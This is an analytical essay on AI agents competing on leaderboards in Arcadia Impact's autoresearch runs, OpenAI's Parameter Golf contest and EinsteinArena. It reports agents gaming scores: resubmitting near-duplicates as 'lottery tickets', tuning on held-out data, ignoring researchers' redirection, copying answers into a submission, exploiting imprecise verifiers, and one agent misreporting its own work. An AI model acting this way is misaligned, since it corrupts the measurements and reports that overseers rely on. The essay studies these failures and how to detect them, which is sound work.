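In August 2026 Arcadia Impact published an account of three autoresearch runs, describing what individual agents did as they competed on a leaderboard. In a run, four to six Claude agents get a task and a description of the score. They usually work for about 16 hours and make a couple of hundred submissions, each containing a hypothesis and a result. A scoring system tests every submission on held-out data and posts the score. The agents can read one another's submissions and the comments on them, and can use a public test while they work.

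The data is held out only in the sense that the agents can't see it. They still learn their score on it after each submission and can use that as feedback, and Arcadia Impact describes no separate final test. A late rise on the leaderboard could therefore come from luck or from tuning submissions to the same data, so the researchers needed another way to judge the work.

Reading the submissions takes a long time and often gives people a wrong impression of the run, so the researchers prefer *check-ins*. They copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no other agents, no leaderboard and no single winner. A judge model then compares the agent's stated goal and conduct with what the researchers wanted, and scores the agent from 0 (working purely for the measurement) to 100 (working purely for the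 intended result). Because the questions go to a copy, they don't disturb the run, and the researchers can also ask them after it ends.

### A steady rise on synthetic concepts

In the simplest run, agents looked for ways to teach a model bundles of unrelated concepts, such as red, a dog and a triangle. A model that has learned a bundle should fill in the missing items when given only some of them. The shared score was accuracy on held-out data, and a submission also had to keep the model's coherence above a minimum.

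The score rose in regular steps. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. But some agents' check-in scores had dropped at certain points, and when the team examined those points, it found behaviour the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own run to copy a rival. Another had decided that the public test was uninformative and begun to optimise directly on the held-out score. A third had concluded that its best submissions differed mostly by noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row.

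During its check-in, the third agent said that it was treating similar settings as independent draws because the contest counted each contributor's highest score. Like trying many random seeds, this was a sound way to raise the score. The agent added that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

These three kinds of behaviour differ in how harmful they are. An agent that drops a weak method for a rival's better one may be making good use of its time, although the fleet then explores fewer ideas. Optimising directly on the held-out score makes the shared data a less reliable test for everyone, and near-duplicates only add more chances of a lucky score. Arcadia Impact's researchers think none of this lowered the overall quality of the run. They worry more that someone who believes a run went well will ask an AI to search the logs for what they already expect to find.

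### How far to trust an agent's answers

The researchers acknowledge that an agent can lie in a check-in. A reader of their account went further and argued that a reply to a direct question is the weakest evidence a long run can provide, because the agent's expectations about the questioner partly shape the reply. Asking what the agent would do without a competition also hints at the fault the questioner has in mind. The reader thought the hundreds of submissions were much better evidence, since they record what the agents did.

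An experiment published in October supports this objection. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked seven language models whether they would take various shortcuts at work. They then gave the models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or editing the test file, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 programming episodes. Across the seven models, stated willingness to take shortcuts was almost unrelated to cheating.

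The models' answers also depended on when a question came. Ozer and Nti measured the models' impatience by having them choose between small sums of money now and larger sums later. A sentence about being under pressure raised measured impatience 2.8-fold at the start of a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier answer, probably because a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A check-in also arrives in the middle of a conversation, so its wording could have a similar effect.

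These results don't transfer directly to the check-ins, which cover work in progress rather than hypothetical dilemmas. Arcadia Impact's agents were also Claude models, and the two Claude models in the experiment never cheated. They reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 episodes. When the other five models cheated, they recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of cases but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30%.

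Claude models can misdescribe their work too. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to reduce an image classifier's training time. In the final report of one run, the agent took credit for several parts of the program it had started with. It also claimed that training had originally taken about 12 seconds, when it had taken about 2.2.

Check-ins are therefore most useful for deciding which parts of a run to inspect. After a low score, a researcher can read the submissions from that part to see whether the agent was sending in near-duplicates. A high score is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

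### An essay scored by judge models

The worst of the three runs had the least measurable goal. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers adopt Claude's opinions about safety by talking to it. Language models judged the post on several criteria. Arcadia Impact's researchers had low expectations because nobody had a clear way to evaluate the result, but they hoped the agents would keep adding evidence and improving the argument.

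After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the wording and the order of sentences. The agents had figured out almost immediately how the judging worked and that it was noisy. One noted that the same text had scored 5.75 and 3.0, while the scores of all drafts ranged from 3.0 to 7.33. Chance alone could move a text's score across more than half of that range. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky score. This took almost no effort, whereas finding new evidence took work and might not have impressed the judges.

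The researchers tried to stop this during the run. In comments on the submissions, they told the agents to try new things. The agents made slightly larger edits, gained nothing and went back to resubmitting. The researchers then changed the scoring weights. The agents found that half of the score now came from a model acting as a debater, held practice debates with their own models, and concluded that these scores were noisy as well. Finally, the researchers gave the agents a draft that one researcher had been writing independently. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and returned to their earlier text.

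These interventions conflicted with the original prompt, which told the agents to maximise the score. The agents were still following their first instruction when they ignored the comments. The episode shows that the fleet was hard to redirect once it had started, but it is weaker evidence that the agents would disregard a clear and consistent request.

Arcadia Impact reran the essay task for 16 hours instead of six, with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, a different number of agents and no interventions. The agents again resubmitted identical text, and one called this "a near-zero-downside probe" of whether the score was random. Without any prompting, the fleets in both runs examined Inspect, a framework for testing language models, and found that one of its safety tests was written to use a Claude model. Both then calculated what share of Inspect's code changes Claude had written and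 used this as their main evidence.

Because the rerun changed several conditions at once, it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. But the same behaviour appeared in both runs, which suggests a cause they shared. Possible causes include the noisy judging and the prompt, which fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for arguments on only one side. The researchers concede that agents may have inferred from this framing that misrepresenting results was acceptable, which would have made reward hacking more likely. They plan to investigate this but had not yet run the task with a neutral prompt.

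The combination of competition and a subjective task may also have contributed. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four language models discuss a question, with or without a warning that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On questions with a correct answer, the warning raised the share of answers that drifted off topic over successive rounds from 14.7% to 30.0%. On short persuasive essays, the share rose from 14.7% to 80.7%, and the essays became less factual. But the warning reduced topic drift on open-ended research questions, so subjectivity alone doesn't explain the pattern. The threat of removal was also far more extreme than a low place on a leaderboard.

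In the same experiment, a fair judge that commented on the quality of each proposal cut topic drift in persuasive essays to 9.1%. Arcadia Impact's judges had no such effect, perhaps because its agents were trying to get a higher number. Ma and colleagues' judge also gave scores, but it added specific advice about the task, and their models could not keep resubmitting the same text until its score improved.

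The researcher had written off the rerun completely, but the check-ins showed that some agents had returned to useful research for stretches. One agent, after restarting with an empty conversation, stopped resubmitting its rivals' entries and began to collect and analyse posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to chasing the score. Other agents stopped defending their positions for a while and used outside AI models to test their claims.

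The restarted agent had the same model and task as before, so the contents of its old conversation were probably part of the problem. That conversation would have included many scores and many attempts to beat them. But this was a single restart, and the agent later relapsed, which suggests that clearing the conversation helps only until the leaderboard leads the agent to compete again.

### Resubmission without rivals

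The agent that submitted near-duplicates in the synthetic-concepts run blamed the competition, but agents working alone do the same thing. In Fulcrum's experiment, each agent had no rivals and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It had to train a network to 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 found a real improvement, cutting the time from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds in its best run by starting with smaller images and enlarging them during training, along with some engineering work.

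The agent also tried to get its training jobs assigned to computers that were slightly faster than others. In one run, it spent about 60 rounds resubmitting in the hope of getting one. The scoring system combined the results of identical code, which should have averaged out such luck. But in another run, the agent made copies with trivial differences in their code and called them "risk-free lottery tickets".

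The rule for choosing the winner was similar to Arcadia Impact's in that only the best-scoring solution counted. This rule rewards repeated draws whether or not anyone else is competing. It explains the behaviour better than rivalry does, although a rival who takes first place may give an agent a new reason to draw again.

Fable often turned to these methods when it had run out of better ideas. In its best run, it declared the work complete after using about half of its tokens. After an automatic prompt to keep improving until the budget was gone, it noticed that the processor was faster when cool and added a 60-second rest before the timed part of each trial. This cut the measured time by about 0.009 seconds without making training any more efficient.

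Another reader of Arcadia Impact's account described a similar experience from a personal project. The reader had asked Claude Fable to write a program that redraws an image using polygons while keeping it close to the original. Claude could use one set of images freely and submit programs for scoring on a second, hidden set. The reader also held back a final test, told Claude that this was the true target, and warned it not to overfit the other two sets. Claude still spent the last 13 of its 20 submissions on the same algorithm with different random seeds, looking for a better score on the second set.

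The reader concluded that this was an irrational way to pursue the stated goal with so few submissions. But the instructions may have encouraged it by requiring Claude to submit 20 times before finishing. If Claude had no more ideas after seven attempts, it still had to make 13 more. As in Fulcrum's experiment, a demand to continue may have produced activity that only looked like progress. Even so, mentioning a final test wasn't enough to make Claude use those submissions for something better.

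A small controlled experiment found that reminders were similarly weak. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve a public score while the answers used to compute it were in the agents' own files. A simulated user kept demanding a higher score. Four agents each attempted three tasks under each version of the prompt. All 12 runs exploited the answers under the ordinary prompt, and nine still did when the prompt said to treat the answers as a held-out test. Only one did when the prompt explicitly banned using them for training, tuning or prediction.

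In one case where the milder wording failed, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the reminder and decided not to train on the answers, then copied them into its submission. Its public score was a perfect 1.00, and its score on private data was 0.01. The reminder stated the data's purpose, but the agent had to work out which uses were not allowed.

At Arcadia Impact, even direct requests to stop resubmitting had little effect. This may be because they came late and contradicted the original prompt, whereas the ban in this experiment was in the instructions from the start. Ozer and Nti also eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes of a follow-up by stating at the start that the specification took priority over a contradictory test. Neither experiment involved near-duplicates, so it is still unknown how well an early ban would work against them.

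### The run whose score reached its ceiling

The shared score failed in Arcadia Impact's most successful run. The agents had to make a behaviour trained into a model survive fine-tuning (further training) while preserving the model's general ability. Each submission went through a fixed round of fine-tuning, and the scoring system then measured whether the behaviour remained and how capable the model still was.

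The agents immediately reached the maximum score, which the researchers had not intended. Unable to raise their score further, the agents wrote harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They eventually found an approach that met the original aim, and the researchers judged the result correct and useful. Checking it took effort because the agents' descriptions had become so full of private shorthand that people struggled to follow them. In an otherwise identical rerun with one fewer agent, the agents again noticed that they had reached the maximum score, wrote harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

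The researchers think that agents who can't pursue the letter of a task are free to pursue its spirit. The rerun makes it unlikely that the first success was a fluke, but both runs used the same task. The agents also still optimised scores, replacing an easy one with harder ones they had designed themselves. They could do this because an agent can test whether a behaviour survives tougher fine-tuning. An agent writing an essay has no similar way to check whether the essay is good. The second run may have gone well mainly because its aim was easy to test.

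Once a score reaches its maximum possible value, agents also can't gain from luck, because near-duplicate submissions can't raise it. By contrast, another draw from the judges could always beat the record in the essay run, and another submission could always land on a faster computer in Fulcrum's experiment. Luck can still raise a score that has merely stopped improving, as Fable's behaviour showed when it thought it had finished.

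In the earlier model of two contributors competing for a prize, once both had reached the maximum score, they would gain nothing by working on the score further, but this wouldn't give them a reason to do real work. The agents at Arcadia Impact presumably continued because their task description, or habits from their training, led them to keep looking for improvements. Whether this produces good research depends on the agents' judgement.

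Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested that judgement on two questions from unpublished conference papers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing for each question, with no numerical target for the research itself. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers. They knew an AI had written them, which might have biased the reviews, but they clearly rejected both, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

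The researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when experiments went against them, but often too early, based on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents stopped with more than half their model credits unspent. The agents could request AI reviews of their drafts. When a review identified basic problems, they usually narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Some collaborators thought that settling so early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

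This limits what removing a score can achieve, although these questions were much more open than Arcadia Impact's fine-tuning task. Agents can also do useful work while competing on a score they can keep raising. In Anthropic's August experiments, agents competed on safety benchmarks and found methods that also helped on hidden ones. To separate the effect of a ceiling on the score from that of an easily tested aim, researchers would need to run several tasks with and without a ceiling and judge all the results on a final test.

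## OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest

Parameter Golf, an open contest that OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, had far more contributors to check than the handful of agents that Arcadia Impact's researchers watched. The task was to train the best possible language model in at most ten minutes on eight H100s, powerful Nvidia chips for AI work. The code and the trained model together had to fit in 16 MB (16 million bytes). After training, the model had another ten minutes on the same hardware to predict web pages from a public collection called FineWeb.

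### Bits per byte

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token costs 1 bit, and if it gave 0.01, the token costs about 6.6 bits. The contest added up these costs and divided by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p* / number of bytes

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Lower scores are better, so drift here means that the score falls without matching progress. A model that treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely scores 8. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, and the best accepted entry reached 1.0565.

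Suppose a model splits a 1,000-byte text into 400 tokens and needs an average of 3 bits for each. The total is 1,200 bits, so the model scores 1.20 bits per byte. Another model might split the same text into 270 longer tokens, which are harder to guess and need an average of 4.2 bits each. Its total is 1,134 bits, so it scores 1.13 and is the better model, even though it needs more bits per token.

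If a bug in the first model's scoring code counted 100 spaces twice, the code would divide 1,200 bits by 1,100 bytes and report 1.09. The score would improve by about two-thirds as much as it did in the whole six-week contest, without any change in the model's predictions. According to a copy of the contest rules hosted by Mintlify, organisers would disqualify entries with such errors and look much more carefully at any change to how text is split into tokens.

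Contributors had the scoring text and the scoring code, so they could score their own entries as often as they liked. The text was therefore a feedback set. OpenAI's account of the contest mentions no final test on other text.

### How good ideas spread

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and more than 2,000 submissions, with hundreds arriving per day in the busiest periods. The vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents. Besides a place on the leaderboard, standout participants could get an invitation to interview at OpenAI, according to the sponsor Runpod.

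Every submission was a pull request (a proposed addition to a public code repository), so anyone's agent could read and reuse it. Many were small changes to a leading entry. OpenAI says this was often useful because strong ideas spread quickly and other people refined them.

An example is CaseOps, a way of handling capital letters. A model's vocabulary usually has separate entries for "the", "The" and "THE", which wastes space in a very small model. One contributor had tried converting all text to lower case, but the organisers rejected this because it destroyed information the model was supposed to predict. CaseOps keeps the information by putting a short marker before each capitalised word, and it counts the bytes of the original text.

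In CodeSOTA's copy of the official leaderboard, the first accepted CaseOps entry is number 1729, dated 19 April, with a score of 1.0678. Number 1736, dated the same day, added two other changes and reached 1.0655. Later records built on these two entries, as the organisers of a public contest hope will happen.

### How invalid ideas spread

OpenAI also describes a harmful form of copying. When an entry that broke the rules had an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept developing it. OpenAI gives no example, but the public record contains several.

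The clearest example involves a technique called SLOT, which leaves the trained model unchanged and, during scoring, tunes a small set of extra numbers to correct the model's predictions on each stretch of text. The standard version tunes them on the same 96 tokens it is about to be scored on, so it in effect uses the answers to make its predictions. Anthony Maio, a consultant who used AI agents to research other entries, describes taking the idea from two earlier submissions. The scores in the table come from his *Return to the Competition*.

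| Submission | What changed | Claimed score |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | Maio's earlier model, without SLOT | 1.1229 |
| 1229 | Another contributor's entry with SLOT | 0.9300 |
| 1303 | Maio adds SLOT, with 16 tuning steps per stretch | 0.9462 |
| 1313 | 24 steps and two other new settings | 0.8637 |
| 1321 | 48 steps | 0.7406 |
| Copy of 1313 | Another contributor compresses the model better | 0.7271 |

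Maio's underlying model hardly changed after the first row. He asked seven AI models to review his code, and they agreed on three bugs, none of which was the leak. Fixing the bugs made the score worse, so he concluded that he could trust only the number from the scoring script, but SLOT was artificially improving that number. He had doubts as the scores kept falling, and held back a version with 64 steps because he thought it was too aggressive.

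According to Maio, submission 1240 had already shown that SLOT broke the rules, because changing one of the tokens to be predicted altered the predictions at other positions. When Maio tuned only on earlier text, the score was 1.1775, slightly worse than the 1.1602 without SLOT, though he describes it as a small improvement. Either way, nearly all of SLOT's apparent benefit came from the leak. No score from this chain appears on the accepted leaderboard.

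Maio chose his own direction, so his case shows a person and his AI tools following an invalid idea together. The contest's pages on GitHub (2026) contain an example closer to OpenAI's description. Notes saved in one participant's code on 27 March were probably written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since they link to its sessions. They discuss entries that read the text twice, first recording which tokens follow which and then using that record to predict the same tokens. The notes describe one such entry as "likely legal" and recommend this approach over improving the model's design. An organiser ruled that entries of this kind leak the answers.

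The notes also list a claimed score of 0.0274 among the day's findings. At that rate, 1,000 bytes of unfamiliar web text would compress to less than four bytes, which should have been a warning that something was wrong.

### The script that leaked the test

The most damaging copying came from the chain that had spread CaseOps. According to the participant leon2k2k2k, in *Parameter Golf*, contributors had been copying a script for preparing CaseOps data since entry 1736. The contest scored models on the first 50,000 documents in the collection, but by default the script reserved only the first 10,000 for testing and put the rest into the training data, which therefore included 80% of the test documents.

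On 30 April, the last day, a clean entry set a record of 1.0576. Entries with claimed scores of 1.047 and 1.043 soon followed. Their improvements were more than ten times as large as those between recent records, and contributors traced them to the fault in the script. Most of those affected had inherited the script without knowing about the fault. The person who submitted the 1.043 entry had been the first to find and fix it, eight days earlier, but it came back the same day it was fixed.

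Nobody had to chase the score dishonestly, or even choose a doubtful technique, for this to happen. A contributor who copies a good idea also copies the code around it, and is less likely to look for a fault when the score improves. The leak was noticeable partly because it was so large. If the script had exposed 5% of the test documents, the gain might have looked like another ordinary record.

### False scores in later research

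Some entries inflated their scores through faulty arithmetic. They combined a language model with an older compression method that predicts each byte from what usually follows the few bytes before it. This required converting the model's probabilities for whole tokens into probabilities for single bytes, and the entries made the mistake of taking a root of each token's probability.

A discussion on GitHub gives an example in which two tokens of two bytes each begin with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each, while the one-byte token "b" has 0.5. Each two-byte token adds the square root of its probability, 0.5, to the probability of "a", which comes to 1. Adding 0.5 for "b" makes a total of 1.5, although probabilities must add up to 1. A model can then give high probabilities to several alternatives at once and seem to predict all of them well. According to leon2k2k2k, these entries claimed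 scores between 0.8 and 1.0, but a correct version of the method did worse than the baseline.

These scores may also have skewed the results of *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a study that compared contest submissions that used a given technique with those that didn't. Among 429 strong submissions, almost every technique's apparent benefit disappeared. The main exception was a method that predicts from short sequences of earlier tokens. Submissions that used it scored 0.08 better on average. Byte-level mixing also seemed to help a little.

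Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions with scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks, but kept those between 0.9 and 1.0, none of which had been verified. Much of the doubtful work fell in this range. Only 28 submissions in the dataset used the method with the largest benefit, so a few false scores could account for most of that benefit. The winning entry did use a legitimate version of token prediction, but the last accepted records each improved the score by only about 0.001. Paudel and Sheshappanavar suggest that open contests can work as "living ablation studies", meaning tests of which components matter, but this depends on removing invalid entries first.

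### Learning from text already scored

The organisers accepted some techniques that also changed the model during scoring. In *test-time training*, the model is scored on a passage and only then trains on it before moving to the next. SLOT instead tunes on a passage before the final score.

The order matters because bits per byte measures how small a file the model could compress the text into. Someone unpacking that file from the beginning would already have the earlier passages, so they could make the same changes to the model before unpacking the next one. They could not train on a passage they had not yet unpacked, as SLOT would require.

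OpenAI says test-time training was valid under the rules but needed careful review. It singles out entry 77 as pushing the boundary while remaining reviewable. That entry adapted its model only to passages already scored, and it discarded the changes at the end of each document. The rules had encouraged aggressive and creative ways of evaluating models.

Whether this served the research aim depends on how broadly the aim is defined. Paudel and Sheshappanavar present the contest as relevant to language models on phones and other small devices. Later entries fit that purpose poorly, because they also retrained the main model on documents already scored. According to leon2k2k2k, this retraining took about 480 of the 600 seconds available for scoring, on eight H100s. A phone might hold the model but could not run this procedure. The retraining also weakens the ten-minute limit on training, because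 the model keeps learning during scoring.

OpenAI said it also wanted to engage researchers with a new, tightly constrained problem and find talented people. Test-time training, in which a model learns from the text at hand, is a legitimate way to make a small model predict better, and a user could benefit from it on real documents. The late gains were modest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar credit a staged version with moving the record from 1.061 to 1.058. Test-time training therefore served OpenAI's goals reasonably well, but scores that use it are a weaker measure of how good the 16 MB model is by itself.

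A simpler change to evaluation had a much larger effect. The baseline was scored on separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had almost no context when predicting each block's first tokens. Contributors switched to overlapping blocks that gave each scored token at least 960 earlier tokens as context. This improved the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total gain, without changing the model. The switch removed an unfair handicap, since a user would normally let the model see the earlier text, but it required 16 times as many passes through the model.

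By contrast, entry 1019 improved the submitted model itself. Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits saves space but loses accuracy, and sample text helps show where precision matters most. This entry had the trained model generate the sample text. OpenAI reviewed this carefully as well, but the result was a better model within the size limit, which was the goal of the contest.

### Reruns, an automated reviewer and the missing error rate

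OpenAI reran every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that it had been a record when submitted. This protects against false reports and scores that depended on unusually fast hardware. Maio found that supposedly identical rented machines took anywhere from 91 to 216 milliseconds per training step. The fastest could process 2.4 times as much text in ten minutes as the slowest, so he tested each machine and abandoned the slow ones. A rerun on the organisers' machines removes much of this advantage.

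The rules also guarded against lucky random seeds. A new record had to beat the old one by a set margin, with enough runs to show a *p*-value below 0.01, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a result. The organisers seem to have relaxed this threshold near the end. CodeSOTA's copy of the leaderboard lists *p*-values of 0.011 and 0.014 for the last two records, and 0.188 for one a few days earlier. The order of the last few entries is therefore uncertain, but the total improvement since March is far too large to be luck.

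Rerunning an entry does not reveal a mistake in its code. The faulty CaseOps script would have produced the same inflated score on OpenAI's machines. Fixing the problem meant changing the data and training again. One contributor did this with a design submitted before the deadline, and the organisers accepted the new score of 1.0565 on 1 May under a grace policy. The corrected entry won, so the design had made real progress.

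The organisers could not inspect hundreds of submissions a day by hand, so they built a triage tool based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The tool monitored new entries and flagged some for human review. Participants also built tools to check entries against the rules, and one contributor and a coding agent ran a bulletin explaining the leading methods. Some contributors listed the rules they had followed, but these lists were only their own claims. One entry on GitHub (2026) claimed that its probabilities were properly normalised and that it scored 0.3922, far below any score on the accepted leaderboard.

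Maio says the official leaderboard had not changed for eight days when, on 27 March, the organisers banned a family of techniques, including the one used in his own entry, which had scored 0.9642. In the meantime, contributors and their agents had been using unreviewed scores to decide what to build next. A faster ruling would have prevented some wasted work, and a clearer rule at the start might have prevented more.

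OpenAI doesn't report how many submissions were invalid, or how many of those the triage tool caught or missed. Its account shows that invalid ideas were copied, but not how often or how well the remedies worked. The 48 suspected leaks found by Paudel and Sheshappanavar are 3.2% of the 1,478 submissions with a score, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of invalid submissions, because it omits invalid entries with less extreme scores and not every suspected case was confirmed. There was also no similar contest without agents, so the contest doesn't show whether agents copy invalid ideas more often than people do.

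### A track judged on technical interest

Alongside the record leaderboard, OpenAI ran a track for experimental work, where it cared more about whether an approach was technically interesting than about how well it performed. The 15 favourites it highlighted included models that do not write text one token after another and models that change how they divide text into tokens. Its top three were not necessarily the three with the best scores.

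Half of the entries on this track's leaderboard beat the baseline of 1.22, and the best reached 1.12. The main track passed 1.12 within its first week, so the alternatives were competitive with early records but well behind the final ones. OpenAI found the results encouraging and thought agents were especially useful here because they made speculative ideas easy to try.

Judging by interest removes the reward for a lucky seed or a tiny gain, but it relies on the judges' taste and takes their time. OpenAI has not reported whether any of its favourites led to further research. The track gave contributors a reason to try designs that the main leaderboard discouraged. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that, across the contest, submissions using state-space models, an alternative to the usual language model design, scored 0.156 worse on average than the others. An agent choosing its next experiment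 based on the record leaderboard would have had little reason to try a state-space model.

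## EinsteinArena: open mathematics problems with public verifiers

In some mathematical problems, the shared score is much closer to the research aim than it was in Parameter Golf. If the aim is to fit more spheres into an arrangement than anyone has before, a program can count the spheres and check that none overlap. Nobody needs a final test, because luck doesn't inflate the result. An arrangement that an agent finds on its ten-thousandth attempt is as valid as one it finds on its first.

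On 19 March 2026 Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI models, launched EinsteinArena, a platform for open mathematics problems. Anyone can send an agent to it (Together AI, *EinsteinArena*, 2026). The agent gets a list of problems, each with an exact statement, a submission format and the code of the *verifier*, the program that checks and scores submissions. It can download earlier solutions, post in a problem's discussion thread and submit its own attempt. The verifier runs in a sandbox, and the public leaderboard updates immediately.

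Publishing the verifier helps agents look for loopholes, but it also lets anyone rerun a claimed record or report a fault. Most of the verifiers always give the same submission the same score, so resubmitting identical work, as the agents at Arcadia Impact did with their essay, gains nothing.

To take first place, a submission has to beat the leader by a minimum amount. The Ladder has a similar threshold, which limits what contributors learn about hidden labels. EinsteinArena has no hidden labels, so its threshold is meant to stop agents from taking the lead through tiny numerical fluctuations. The right margin depends on the problem. A gain of a trillionth is close to meaningless for a constant that mathematicians know to four decimal places, but in the sphere problem, a drop from a trillionth to exactly zero can solve the problem.

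### The kissing number in dimension 11

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as anyone can check with coins. In 1694 Isaac Newton thought the answer in three dimensions was 12, while the astronomer David Gregory thought it was 13. Newton was right, but mathematicians didn't prove it until 1953.

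The answer in 11 dimensions is still unknown. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov found an arrangement of 592 spheres. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps those that score well, found one of 593.

An arrangement of 594 spheres either works or doesn't, and a score that only said yes or no would give an agent no idea whether it was getting closer. EinsteinArena uses a continuous penalty that AlphaEvolve's developers had used before. An agent submits one vector *x*ᵢ for each sphere, and the verifier scales every vector to length 2, which puts a sphere of radius 1 in contact with the central one. It then computes

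*C* = Σ max(0, 2 − *d*ᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of spheres and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of spheres *i* and *j*. Spheres that are at least 2 apart add nothing, and overlapping spheres add the amount by which they fall short. The aim is a total of zero.

A penalty near zero doesn't prove that a valid arrangement exists. If the task were to place seven coins around a central one, the lowest possible penalty would be about 1.85, reached when the coins are evenly spaced and each overlaps its neighbours. For 594 spheres in 11 dimensions, nobody knew in advance whether the lowest possible penalty was zero or slightly above it.

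An agent can also lower the penalty a lot without adding to mathematical knowledge. If it takes the known arrangement of 593 spheres and places a 594th exactly on top of one of them, the penalty is 2. An entry with a penalty of 0.156 has removed 92% of that, but the largest known valid arrangement still has 593 spheres.

Agents spent much effort at about that level, according to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), the organisers' paper on the platform. The agent CHRONOS first lowered the penalty in small steps. Another, Gradient, found a different arrangement with a penalty of about 0.156, and several agents then made small improvements to it. On 8 April the agent alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement with another geometry and a penalty of 0.0119.

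Over the following hours, agents took turns at the top of the leaderboard as they improved the new arrangement. It had 17,088 pairs of spheres that touched or slightly overlapped, and later entries kept the same pairs. The agents had to get all 17,088 distances right by adjusting only 6,534 coordinates, which give the positions of the 594 spheres. An irregular arrangement would be very unlikely to satisfy so many conditions at once, so the shrinking overlaps suggested that an exact, highly regular solution was close by.

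To reduce the overlap further, the agents used LSQR, a standard method for large least-squares problems. When the overlaps are tiny, moving a sphere changes its distance from its neighbours almost in proportion to the movement, so an agent can calculate corrections for all the spheres together instead of one by one. This reduced the total overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰. By then many coordinates were almost whole numbers, and the agents replaced values such as 1.9999… with 2. An entry by an agent called KawaiiCorgi had a penalty of exactly zero, which raised the record from 593 to 594.

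The organisers first set the problem for 594 spheres, then extended it to 604. By 11 April there was a valid arrangement of 604 spheres, which Together AI credited to the agents.

The arrangement of 604 spheres has a core of 496 vectors with whole-number coordinates. Sixteen of them have a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 2 or −2. The other 480 have four non-zero coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, which also gives a length of 2. The coordinates of the remaining 108 vectors include multiples of √2, so the construction is exact but not entirely in whole numbers.

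People can check by hand that the spheres don't overlap. Two spheres don't overlap if the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is at most 2. For example, 96 of the new vectors have two coordinates of size 1 among the first eight and a part of length √2 in the last three. A core vector that extends into the last three coordinates shares at most one of the two coordinates of size 1, which adds at most 1 to the dot product. The last three coordinates add at most √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94. The total is at most about 1.94, so no such pair overlaps.

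Other mathematicians now list 604 as the record for dimension 11, for example in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) and *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026).

### Repairs to the verifier

The kissing-number verifier used ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits and can't distinguish a distance of 2 from one of 2 − 10⁻²⁰, so it could have accepted an arrangement in which spheres still overlapped. Rounding errors over thousands of pairs could also add up to more than the 10⁻¹³ of overlap that remained. This is a case of extremal Goodhart, because the verifier worked until the agents pushed the score beyond the range its arithmetic could measure.

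The organisers rewrote the verifier overnight, while agents were still submitting, and eventually moved it to 80-digit arithmetic. Even this precision can't prove an arrangement valid by itself, because an overlap of 10⁻⁹⁰ would still round to zero. The proof for 604 spheres uses the exact coordinates.

The organisers often had to strengthen their verifiers on other problems too. They mention invalid solutions, numerical instability and overflow, where a number is too large for the computer's format. They conclude that verification needs ongoing maintenance, and that verifiers must be public and reproducible because agents optimise so aggressively against them.

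AlphaEvolve's users had run into the same difficulties. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied the system to 67 problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. In their first problem, they let it propose any function and estimated the function's score by numerical integration, which samples a curve at selected points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing wildly irregular functions for which this sampling gave impossibly high scores.

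Terence Tao, who worked on that study, gives another example in a blog post (the surviving copy is titled *math discovery at scale*). The team asked AlphaEvolve for a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it. The verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the points in almost the same place.

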